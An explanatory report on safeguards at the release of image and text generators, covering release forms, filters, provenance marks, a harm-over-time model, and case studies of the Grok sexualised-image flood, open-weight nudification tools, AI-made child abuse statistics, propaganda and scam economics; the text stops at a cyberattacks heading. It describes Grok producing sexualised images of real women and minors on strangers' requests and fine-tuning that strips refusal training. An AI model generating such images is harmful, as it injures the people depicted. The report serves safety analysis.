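# Release-time safeguards for image and text generators: preventing harm before platforms and regulators can respond

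## Generators, forms of release and the harms at issue

A generative AI system is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, puts the output of its image tools alone at more than three billion pictures a week. Most of those are presumably harmless, such as posters, diagrams and holiday cards, but generative systems can also turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude or write a convincing letter that appears to come from someone's bank. A *release-time safeguard* is a measure against such misuse that is in place on the day a system becomes available, as opposed to one that the provider adds after seeing the harm. Which safeguards a provider can use depends on how the generator works and what exactly the provider releases.

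### How a request becomes an output

Text and image generators both rely on a neural network, which consists of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer trains the network by running an immense number of examples through it, and after each mistake an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is a little closer to correct. When training ends, the model is, for practical purposes, a file of weights that anyone who has a copy and a powerful enough computer can run.

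A text generator splits the request into short pieces of words and uses its weights to calculate how likely each possible next piece is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This process does not check whether the result is true or whether anyone should have it.

Many image generators use diffusion, which *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) explains. In training, the developer adds noise to pictures and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the words of the request. Some newer systems have no separate image model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into a language model, which can also transform a supplied photograph. This is a large change for misuse, because a single ordinary photograph of the target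 may now be enough.

A model is only one part of the product the public uses. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and filters. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the rest of the system, including its filters.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It can add an ability (Hawkins and colleagues give the homely case of a model that gets better at livestock after training on pictures of cows) or restore one that the developer took out. It used to be expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made it cheap by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on, an *adapter*. If one layer of the model is a grid of numbers W, the adapter supplies two thin grids, B and A, and the layer then works as

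W′ = W + BA

A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter 16 columns wide for that layer holds 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000, which is less than one percent as many.

Training an adapter to reproduce one real person's face takes as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a good consumer graphics card. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants for depicting identifiable people, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined closely, 96 percent targeted women. They judged the variants' purpose from names, tags and descriptions and generated no images, so the figures measure the supply of models, not how many pictures people made with them. They also could not count what circulates in private groups.

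### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out a scale of six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, programming interface, downloadable and fully open. It replaces the choice between open and closed that people often argue about. Systems nearer the open end are easier for outsiders to study and harder for the provider to control. The biggest step is between a *hosted model*, which runs on its provider's computers, and an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The table adapts the scale to the choices a provider faces.

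| Form of release | Who gets it | What the provider can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Closed test group | Staff and invited testers | Filter, log, suspend a tester, withdraw the model before the public has come to rely on it |
| App or website | Anyone, usually with an account | Filter every request and output, log, suspend accounts, switch a feature off for everybody |
| Programming interface (API) | Developers who build the model into their own products | The same, plus limits on volume; but the provider may see only the developer and not the person typing |
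| Verified customers | People or organisations whose identity and purpose the provider has checked | The same, plus revoking access customer by customer; shared passwords remain a weak spot |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Take down its own copy, publish a newer version, sue under the licence; it cannot filter, log, suspend or recall |

A provider can verify users whether it offers a model through an app, an API or a download, but verification works badly with downloads because a vetted researcher can pass the file on. Solaiman notes that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted launch. Removing copies from the big model-sharing sites still deters casual misusers, according to Bengio and colleagues, but not determined ones.

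Developers also choose when each group gets access. A *staged release* gives access to successively larger groups, with a review between stages, as OpenAI did over nine months in 2019 with the language model GPT-2. If the first group consists of people who protect others, such as security teams, the interval before the public gets the model is called a *defender-first window*.

Not everyone who is allowed to download a model is able to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Meta's large open-weight text model Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of a server. Renting is cheaper, and much smaller models run on a personal computer. An image model with a face adapter doesn't require that expense. A simple website built on either kind of model removes the need for technical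 skill, which is how image models reached schoolchildren as undressing apps. The number of people who can misuse a model therefore depends heavily on cost and convenience, as well as on whether the model is open.

### Where a safeguard can act

*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) sorts the technical measures into three groups: changes to the training data, changes to the model, and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Providers can also act on accounts and on finished files. If input and output filters are counted separately, a provider can act at six points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for an image generator released in September 2026, is a convenient example because it covers nearly all of them.

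The earliest safeguards apply to the training data. *Data filtering* removes content that developers do not want the model to learn to produce. OpenAI uses classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, to reduce explicit material, including sexual content involving minors. Developers then train the model itself to decline harmful requests, or use "unlearning" methods to suppress a particular ability. Both kinds of safeguard remain in place when someone downloads the weights. Fine-tuning can undo both, although Bengio and colleagues report that data filtering shows promise for making open-weight models harder to tamper with.

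The remaining points exist only where the provider runs the generator, with the partial exception of marks on files. At the account level, the provider can check identity or age, cap the number of outputs, watch for patterns and suspend the account. OpenAI says it suspends accounts in some cases of continuing biological misuse. An *input filter* checks the text and any uploaded image before generation, and an *output filter* checks the result before delivery. OpenAI runs both, and it also examines text and photograph together because a harmless photograph and a harmless-looking instruction can produce a harmful edit.

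The share of forbidden pictures prevented at each of these points varies by subject. OpenAI tested the system with prompts written to provoke such pictures. When the prompts aimed at violence, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, returned an acceptable picture 83.1 percent of the time, and blocking stopped most of the rest. When they aimed at sexual content, 10.4 percent of the results were acceptable, blocking stopped 89.1 percent and 0.52 percent got through. Without blocking, about nine in ten of the sexual prompts would have produced a forbidden picture. The results rely on OpenAI's own prompts and automated labels, and they do not measure how often real users ask for such pictures.

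A provider can change a filter quickly, whereas new training data or retraining takes time and money, as Hao and colleagues point out. But filters also produce *false refusals*, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. A filter may not be able to tell sexual content from other nudity, or a consenting subject from one who never agreed, so a strict setting will also block legitimate requests from some artists and medical illustrators.

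The last point where a safeguard can act is the published file. A *provenance mark* is a watermark or signed metadata showing that an AI system made the file, and which one. OpenAI attaches metadata in an industry format called C2PA and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. People can strip or damage these marks. Even an intact mark has no effect until somebody checks for it, and by then the picture already exists.

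### The harms, and the moment they occur

*Non-consensual intimate imagery* means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. In this report, the images are mostly AI-generated. A *nudification tool* is an app, site or feature that alters a photograph so that the person appears undressed. *CSAM* (child sexual abuse material) includes AI-generated material. The press often writes "deepfake pornography". *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) explains that activists reject this phrase because "pornography" implies consent.

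Ding and colleagues separate three acts grouped under one label: making the image, distributing it, and threatening to do either to extort money. The distinction matters because a safeguard may catch one act and miss another. CSAM is harmful from the moment it exists, and correctly labelling it as AI-made does not reduce that harm. Harm is more debatable when the image is of an adult and nobody else ever sees it, but public polling cited by Bengio and colleagues shows that people overwhelmingly regard the making itself as deeply harmful. Distribution adds to the harm through lost work, harassment and withdrawal from life online.

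The victims are mostly women and girls, and many are not famous. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent said that someone had generated such images of them. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that an abuser once had to take: finding a tool, obtaining photographs, generating the image in private, and posting it somewhere else. The pause before the last step gave other people a chance to intervene. When the generator is built into a social network, as Grok is on X, a single public post replaces all four steps. Of the targets Fontana and colleagues recorded there, 80.9 percent appeared feminine and 22.7 percent were private individuals.

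Impersonation and false images cause harm when an audience sees and believes them. If a platform removes a fabricated picture of a candidate taking drugs early, for example, it prevents most of the harm, and a provenance mark may also help.

A fraud can succeed by deceiving just one person. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters using cloned voices or faked video, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a relative. Fraudsters can also use text generators to write fluent messages in any quantity. They usually reach their victims by e-mail, phone or private chat, where no moderator is looking.

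Influence operations, meaning organised and often disguised attempts to shift opinion, depend on distribution more than any other harm discussed here. In laboratory studies, AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans. Outside the laboratory, Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI in influence operations is documented but not widespread, and they think the cost of reaching people may limit it. If so, cheaper text alone would increase these operations less than one might fear.

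Dangerous advice covers instructions for weapons or crimes and encouragement to self-harm. The harm comes when the reader acts on the answer, which may hurt the reader or strangers. There is no distribution step, so for a hosted model, the provider is often the only outside party that could have seen the exchange.

### Harmful outputs per day, times days

The *response gap* is the time between the first misuse of a released system and the first measure that substantially reduces it. A very simple model connects it to the amount of harm:

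harm before a response = harmful outputs per day × days until something stops them

Computer security has long had a version of this idea. On his site Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier plotted the danger from a software flaw over time and called the area under the curve the window of exposure. *The Window of Exposure*, from ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, lists two ways to shrink it: restricting what attackers can get hold of, or shortening the time.

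A hypothetical app makes a million images a day, and one in 500 is a non-consensual intimate image, which comes to 2,000 a day. If platforms and authorities take 20 days to stop it, the app will have made 40,000 of these images. A filter that blocked nine in ten of them from launch day would cut the total to 4,000. Without a filter, staff who noticed the problem and switched the feature off after two days would also cut it to 4,000. The filter and the quick withdrawal together would cut it to 400.

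Misuse seldom occurs at a steady rate, and when it grows, delay allows more harm than multiplying the initial daily rate by the number of days would suggest. Suppose a generator produces 100 harmful outputs on the first day and the number doubles daily as word spreads. The total is 3,100 after five days and 102,300 after ten. Stopping the misuse after five days instead of ten would therefore prevent 97 percent of the harmful outputs, compared with 50 percent for a filter that blocks half of them.

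The model treats all outputs as equally harmful, which is wrong when one is a crude fake and another is an image of an abused child, so it is best used within one kind of harm at a time. It stops counting at the response, although images already made continue to circulate. It also ignores *substitutes*, other models or services that give someone seeking to misuse a generator much the same ability. If half the people a filter blocks go elsewhere, the filter has prevented only about half the misuse recorded as blocked in its logs. The daily rate is usually a guess because victims of fraud and abuse often don't report it, and most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents rather than systematic measurement.

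The provider of an open-weight model has little control over the second factor because nobody can recall released copies. The provider's protection therefore has to come from the first factor, through what the developer left out of the training data or built into the weights before release.

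## Forecasting misuse of an image generator

Before launch, a provider has no harmful outputs to count, so it has to forecast the daily number from what people did with earlier generators. Misuse grew at very different speeds in the two best-documented cases. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, came out in August 2022, and undressing websites took about a year to reach more than 20 million visitors a month. In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let people on X edit photographs through its chatbot Grok, and sexualised pictures flooded the site within days.

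### From four steps to one

Fontana and colleagues argue that each of the four old steps (finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating in private, posting elsewhere) was an obstacle. Using the tool took skill or money, and the maker had to find somewhere to post the finished fake and could lose interest or reconsider before posting it. The effects of such small obstacles multiply. If half of those remaining gave up at each step, one in sixteen of the people who felt like making a fake would reach the end. If there were only one step and half gave up there, eight times as many would. These fractions are invented, but they illustrate how a change that seems merely convenient can greatly increase misuse.

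On X, Grok is inside an app that people already have open, the photograph is often in the thread, and Grok publishes the result as a reply. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those replies the person addressing Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover every use of Grok, including fact-checking, but at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. Bouchaud also found cases in which teenagers posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request and strangers replied asking for sexualised versions.

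Because the request is public too, everyone who scrolls past can see the wording and that it worked. The Guardian reported on about 500 such posts, collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, in which users coached one another on prompts. As with an infection, growth then depends on how many further requests each published fake inspires. Suppose the average is 1.5 and a round of copying takes six hours. Twenty requests on Monday morning become about 100 a round by Tuesday morning and 500 by Wednesday morning. If the average is 0.8, the twenty fall to about eight a round in a day. For a generator that people use in private, the average is probably close to zero, since hardly anyone sees the output, and misuse has to spread through advertising and word of mouth.

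Copying may not explain the whole surge, though. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) trace the surge of interest to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. One post by the platform's owner can prompt as much use as many rounds of copying, and the published counts don't separate the two effects. Both effects depend on the generator having a built-in audience.

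Publicity also makes misuse easier to notice. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, one abuser complained that so many people doing this under women's posts would ruin it, and that it should be kept to private groups. Misuse in private groups would probably grow more slowly, but it could continue much longer before outsiders noticed.

### Counting the Grok flood

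People who tried to measure the misuse as it happened saw only a small part of it. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, and called that estimate conservative. DW reported that Reuters counted 102 attempts to put people into bikinis during ten minutes of one Friday. Later estimates averaged about 190 sexualised images a minute over eleven days. The three figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough that early outside estimates look unreliable.

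The total volume is easier to establish. Using data from the analytics company Tweet Binder, Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The daily average rose about fourteenfold, from about 35,000 to about 490,000, before X limited the feature to paying users.

To gauge how many of these images were sexualised, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that it estimated Grok had made from 29 December to 9 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, as sexualised, and 101 as both sexualised and likely to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, so the Center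 estimated that Grok had made 3,002,712 sexualised images, of which 23,338 were likely to show children.

The exactness of that last figure is misleading because it rests on only 101 images. When something rare turns up n times in a random sample, chance alone makes the count vary by about √n from one sample to the next. The usual 95 percent range is therefore

101 ± 1.96 × √101 ≈ 81 to 121 images in the sample

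and multiplying by 231 gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images on X. The same calculation for the 65 percent gives a margin of only 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images either side of three million.

Classification errors could add to the uncertainty from sampling. The Center used an AI tool to classify the images, and if it wrongly flagged one image in a thousand as showing a sexualised child, about 20 of the 101 would be false positives. Any sexualised images of children that the tool missed would make the count too low.

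The definitions matter more than either kind of error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the Center's definition, which covers photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations; people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing; and images of sexual fluids. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women. They ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud used a Google model to classify whether each person wore "minimal attire".

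| Count | Images examined | Dates | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 9 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including anyone in swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |

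Of the images Bouchaud found with people in minimal attire, 81 percent showed women, so women in minimal attire appeared in 43 percent of all the images in that sample. Conger and colleagues' figure for women is 41 percent. The dates overlap only a little, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that the gap between 41 and 65 percent comes largely from what each group chose to count.

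None of the three counts measures consent. Two of the definitions would include the bikini picture that Musk shared of himself, which he plainly didn't object to. Indicator noted that adult performers were asking Grok to undress their own pictures to take advantage of the attention. The Center did not examine the prompts, so its total also includes pictures of people who never existed. All three counts could also miss pictures like one that Bouchaud records, in which Grok put a teenager into an SS uniform at a stranger's request.

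The wording of a request gives a better hint about consent. Nearly three-quarters of the 500 posts in the Trinity College sample asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors, though the sample is small. In Fontana and colleagues' data from February and March 2026, 1,469 of 1,526 confirmed requests described the person pictured as someone else. The researchers call this only a proxy, because a user can write "her" about a consenting partner or "me" about a stranger.

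A forecaster doesn't need to know exactly what share of the 1.8 million images showed real women who had not consented. If one in ten did, that would still be 20,000 a day. Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced that many sexualised images of women about every five hours, although a bikini picture takes far less work than a video and is usually less explicit.

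### The slower route through open weights

Undressing software existed before 2022, but it took skill to use or gave poor results. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in April 2022, made near-photographic pictures from a sentence. OpenAI hosted the model, filtered its training data, and blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) know of no case of people using it at scale to make intimate images of specific individuals. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights that August. It supplied a licence and a sexual-content filter, but neither could prevent misuse by someone running a private copy.

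Misuse then grew as other people made the model easier to use. DreamBooth, released in September 2022, could teach it a new face from three to five photographs. Adapters did this with less computing power and were easy to share. Enthusiasts trained versions on sexual images and built simple interfaces. The early fakes were mostly of celebrities, but these tools let people make fakes of someone from a few pictures in a school yearbook or on a social media page. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company ActiveFence that discussion threads about making such images of private individuals rose by 400 percent between 2022 and 2023.

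Much of this was predictable. In an essay from autumn 2022, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew warned that new interfaces would make harassment steadily easier, and noted that Reddit had already banned several forums devoted to AI pornography. They accepted that somebody would probably have built such a generator eventually, but they objected to the speed. Less than five months separated DALL-E 2 from a comparable model that anyone could run, which left little time for law and safety research to catch up. They also blamed OpenAI for showing that such a generator could be built and publishing much of the method. On that view, a forecast should include what competitors will do with the idea.

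The last stage was commercial nudification sites. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found that 34 providers drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, thirteen months after Stable Diffusion's release. Spam links to these services had increased by more than 2,000 percent since the start of that year. The number of people who made an image was probably much smaller than the number of visitors, because not every visitor became a customer and someone who tried three sites may have been counted three times.

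Different forums now play different roles in this trade. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. On 4chan, experts shared 156 adapters aimed at 141 famous women and taught newcomers to use such files. Reddit had more advertising, with links to 54 commercial nudification apps. Closing one source would therefore leave the other in place. The harm has also spread well beyond famous women. Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported students using these tools on classmates.

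Video seems to be repeating the pattern. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open-weight video models and found that one, Alibaba's Wan 2.x, accounted for 94 percent of the sexual videos they could attribute on Civitai, a large site for sharing models, and 91 percent of the other videos there. The difference was larger on Reddit, where Wan 2.x accounted for 40 percent of search results in sexual forums and 16 percent in ordinary ones. These figures cover sexual content in general and are weak evidence about consent, but they suggest that much misuse involves whichever open model is already popular.

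### What the child-protection figures count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, started monitoring AI-generated material in 2023. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic images and videos in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

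The comparison with 2025 makes the trend look smoother than it was. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the 2025 total 14 percent above 2024's, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. If the IWF counted both years in the same way, still images fell by about a third in 2025 while videos increased sharply, and then still images rose sharply again. The current pace of about 12,600 images a year would still be a record. The figures cover only images that analysts found and assessed, so they also depend on where analysts looked and how many analysts there were. AI-generated material is still a small share of all the CSAM they handle.

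American figures need even more care. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected exploitation from companies and the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These totals count reports, not images, and 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had been scanning training data for suspected CSAM. Amazon's reports contained nothing that investigators could act on.

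NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a more useful figure of more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made CSAM. In about 145,000 of these, users put an existing abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt. In about 30,000, they tried to generate material from an uploaded file and a prompt, and in only about 7,000 had they generated or possessed the finished material. The first two figures are useful for forecasting uploads to an image editor, and the third for forecasting what gets past the filters. The 1.5 million figure is useful for neither. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that press coverage misread the figures for early 2025 as a flood of AI-made abuse material, when 380,000 of the 485,000 reports were Amazon's.

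### Counting people instead of pictures

Counting images doesn't show how many victims there are. The 1.8 million pictures of women from Grok could show a million women or a few thousand, and a fake that stays on one person's phone isn't counted. Surveys can estimate the number of victims more directly. If the ten-country survey's rate of 2.2 percent held in a country of 50 million adults, 1.1 million of them would report being victims. That figure would leave out victims who never learned that the image existed, and it depends on respondents being right about what happened to them.

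The nearest recent evidence on children comes from Report Remove, a helpline that the IWF runs with the counselling service Childline, which lets young people in Britain report sexual images of themselves. According to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 397 reports in 2025 included images that the child believed were fake, as did 420 in the first six months of 2026. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 2026 reports included material illegal under British law. Children have only been able to mark an image as faked since 2025, so some of the rise may be because the option is new. The numbers are much smaller than the survey's, presumably because most victims don't ask for help or don't know where to ask.

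Fontana and colleagues cite interviews in which 75 victims of all kinds of image-based sexual abuse described isolation and broken relationships as well as the initial distress. NCMEC adds that the offender is in many cases someone in the child's life. Likely misusers therefore include classmates and relatives who have no technical skill but already have a photograph, and a safeguard that stops only strangers or experts will miss them.

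### A forecasting checklist

Five features explain much of the difference between these cases. The table applies them to three systems as each stood in its first months.

| Question | DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Grok on X, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output look real? | Nearly | Nearly | Yes |
| Can it alter or imitate a real person's photograph? | Editing, behind filters | Yes, from three to five pictures after a month | Yes, from one picture already on the site |
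| Is there a built-in audience? | No | No | Yes |
| What does a user pay? | Sign-up and a waiting list | Nothing, but needs suitable hardware | Nothing until 8 January |
| Can outsiders adapt it? | No | Yes | No |
| What followed | No known large-scale misuse of this kind | Growth over about a year | Fourteen times as many images within nine days |

Three cases picked with hindsight can't prove that the list works, and DALL-E 2 had much stronger filters than the other two. The questions work best when forecasters answer them as if the system had no filters, so they can find out how much misuse the filters will have to stop.

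Realism no longer separates dangerous image generators from harmless ones. IWF analysts say they often recognise AI-generated material only because they know the victim from earlier images. Nearly every new generator will produce realistic images, so the forecast now depends mostly on whether users can make it depict a specific person. A generator that accepts an uploaded photograph lets every user do this, which once took time and a tool like DreamBooth, so the forecast of its misuse should start high.

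How quickly misuse grows depends mainly on who sees the results. An editor that shows its result only to the person who asked may well attract misuse, but few people will see each fake and imitate it. If the result appears in a public thread, the provider should expect most of the growth in the first week. The company's own interests can also work against preventing misuse. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that traffic was the highest in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

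Charging for access reduces misuse but doesn't end it. The number of images fell sharply when X put Grok's image tools behind a subscription, but nudification services that sell credits have still reached millions of people. In the long run, what matters most is how easily others can adapt the model. Outsiders added nearly everything that made Stable Diffusion convenient for abuse, so the forecast for an open-weight model has to cover what others could build on it within a year, regardless of what it can do at release.

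To turn the answers into a number, a provider has to estimate how many images users will generate each day and what share will be misuse, and both can rise sharply at the same time. Suppose xAI had forecast misuse in mid-December from Grok's usual 35,000 images a day and assumed a share of 3 percent, about what Fontana and colleagues measured months later, after X had added restrictions. It would have expected about 1,000 harmful images a day. Conger and colleagues' estimate works out at 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, and if only a tenth of those were non-consensual, the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about twenty. A provider therefore needs a second forecast for the case in which the feature becomes popular, and its filters and staff have to be able to handle that volume of misuse.

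## Forecasting misuse of a text generator

Counting harmful outputs works reasonably well for an image generator, but a forecast for a text generator should count something else. A scam message does harm only if somebody reads it, believes it and sends money, and most fail. A text generator helps a fraudster or propagandist mainly by letting them write more messages, write in languages they don't speak, and tailor each message to its reader.

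Generated text is also hard to recognise later. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which people mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's 77 percent of the time after five minutes of conversation. Researchers could count Grok's pictures because they appeared under Grok's name. Machine-written e-mails carry no such label, so forecasters depend much more on what providers find in their own logs.

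Generated text can lead to harm in three ways, and each needs its own forecast. People use it to deceive others through fraud, spam sites and influence operations. They also use it to get help with dangerous tasks, such as cyberattacks. Some users are harmed in conversations with a chatbot, often without having asked for anything forbidden.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues analysed the 22,889 articles it published from April to November 2023 in *Generative propaganda* (2025). Until 20 September, the operators copied articles from a few hyperpartisan sites and changed little more than the name of the source. From then on, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state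 media to fit a political slant. The switch can be dated easily because one article from the first day carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

After the site switched to AI-assisted articles, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as their baseline to avoid overstating the increase. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles persuaded readers about as well as the old ones.

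The subjects changed too. A language model scored each article from 0 to 1 for whether it mentioned a given subject, and the average score for guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. Crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. Another of their measures is less convincing. It takes the shares p₁, p₂ and so on of 28 topics within an article and calculates the entropy

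H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero for an article on a single topic and grows as the mixture becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this shows that individual articles became more mixed, and a site could cover many more subjects without any change in that number.

The study covers only one website. Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes inside the operation, and the Hamas attack of 7 October gave every news site more to publish less than three weeks after the switch. The 2.4-fold increase in articles also doesn't measure the increase in harm, because most of the articles were probably there to make the site look like a real newspaper. The operation used the site to spread more than a dozen carefully invented stories. Members of the US Congress repeated one of them, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

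Anyone willing to copy articles could already publish in volume with little effort. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people publishing almost 1,000 items a week at the peak of its 2016 campaign, or about 2.5 per person. DC Weekly's figures imply roughly 500 articles a week from copying alone. With GPT-3 it could publish even more, and searching for a sentence from an article no longer led to the original.

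### Reaching an audience

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, to rate the impact of the influence operations it finds. None of the five it exposed in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) put two operations at the low end of category 4 because they had placed articles on news sites in Argentina and Africa. In October 2026, the company gave its first rating of 5 to a Russian operation in Latin America.

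The operation with the highest score is poor evidence that better text generators made propaganda more effective. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operation's members mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. They ran a fake research centre, and Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of the centre's material appeared to be original research. The Latin American employees who did that research apparently did not know they worked for Russians.

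One case in the February report separates the effect of the text from the effect of the audience better than the scores do. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. Views differed by a factor of about 2,600 and follower counts by about 725. Six posts are not a controlled experiment, but they came from the same model on the same day, and the difference in followers explains most of the difference in views.

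### Fraud, and the price of a message

Scams usually have three stages: a first contact, messages that stir up emotion, and a demand for money. In one case from Cambodia, OpenAI found that scammers had used its models in all three. The scammers wrote advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. Men who responded reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which directed them to Telegram. There, staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing them for larger and larger payments. The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. Their notes suggest that they handled hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

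In another case, fake law firms offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. They most often asked the text generator for translations. A request to translate "How was your day?" looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or a suitor, so a classifier that judges requests one at a time will miss much of this misuse.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a gang wants to send 100,000 personalised opening messages in a month. A writer who earns $4 an hour and writes 20 messages an hour costs 20 cents a message. A generator that uses 500 tokens (pieces of words) per message, at $2 per million tokens, costs a tenth of a cent. Accounts, phone numbers and advertisements add 5 cents a message either way, so using the generator cuts the month's total from $25,000 to $5,100.

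| | With writers | With a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 100,000 messages | $20,000 | $100 |
| Delivering them | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost per delivered message | 25 cents | 5.1 cents |

Writing a message has become 200 times cheaper, but a delivered message is only about five times cheaper. Even a free model would save only another tenth of a cent per message. A gang that sent everyone the same text would have saved almost nothing, because copying text was already free.

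The number of victims grows even less. Suppose one person in 200 replies, the gang's accounts can send 300,000 messages a month before platforms close them, and its staff can handle 600 conversations. If human writers can produce only 100,000 messages, the gang gets 500 conversations. If a generator writes the opening messages, the gang can send all 300,000 and get 1,500 replies, but its staff can answer only 600, a gain of 20 percent. If a chatbot also carries on the conversations, the gang can handle all 1,500, three times as many as with human writers, and the accounts become the limit. Buying more accounts helps until the messages reach people who have already ignored several like them.

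A forecast based on the price of text would therefore be far too high in this case, and one based only on the opening messages would be too low. Providers should also expect people to use the model to get past the next obstacle. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign of social media comments whose operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

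### Help with cyberattacks

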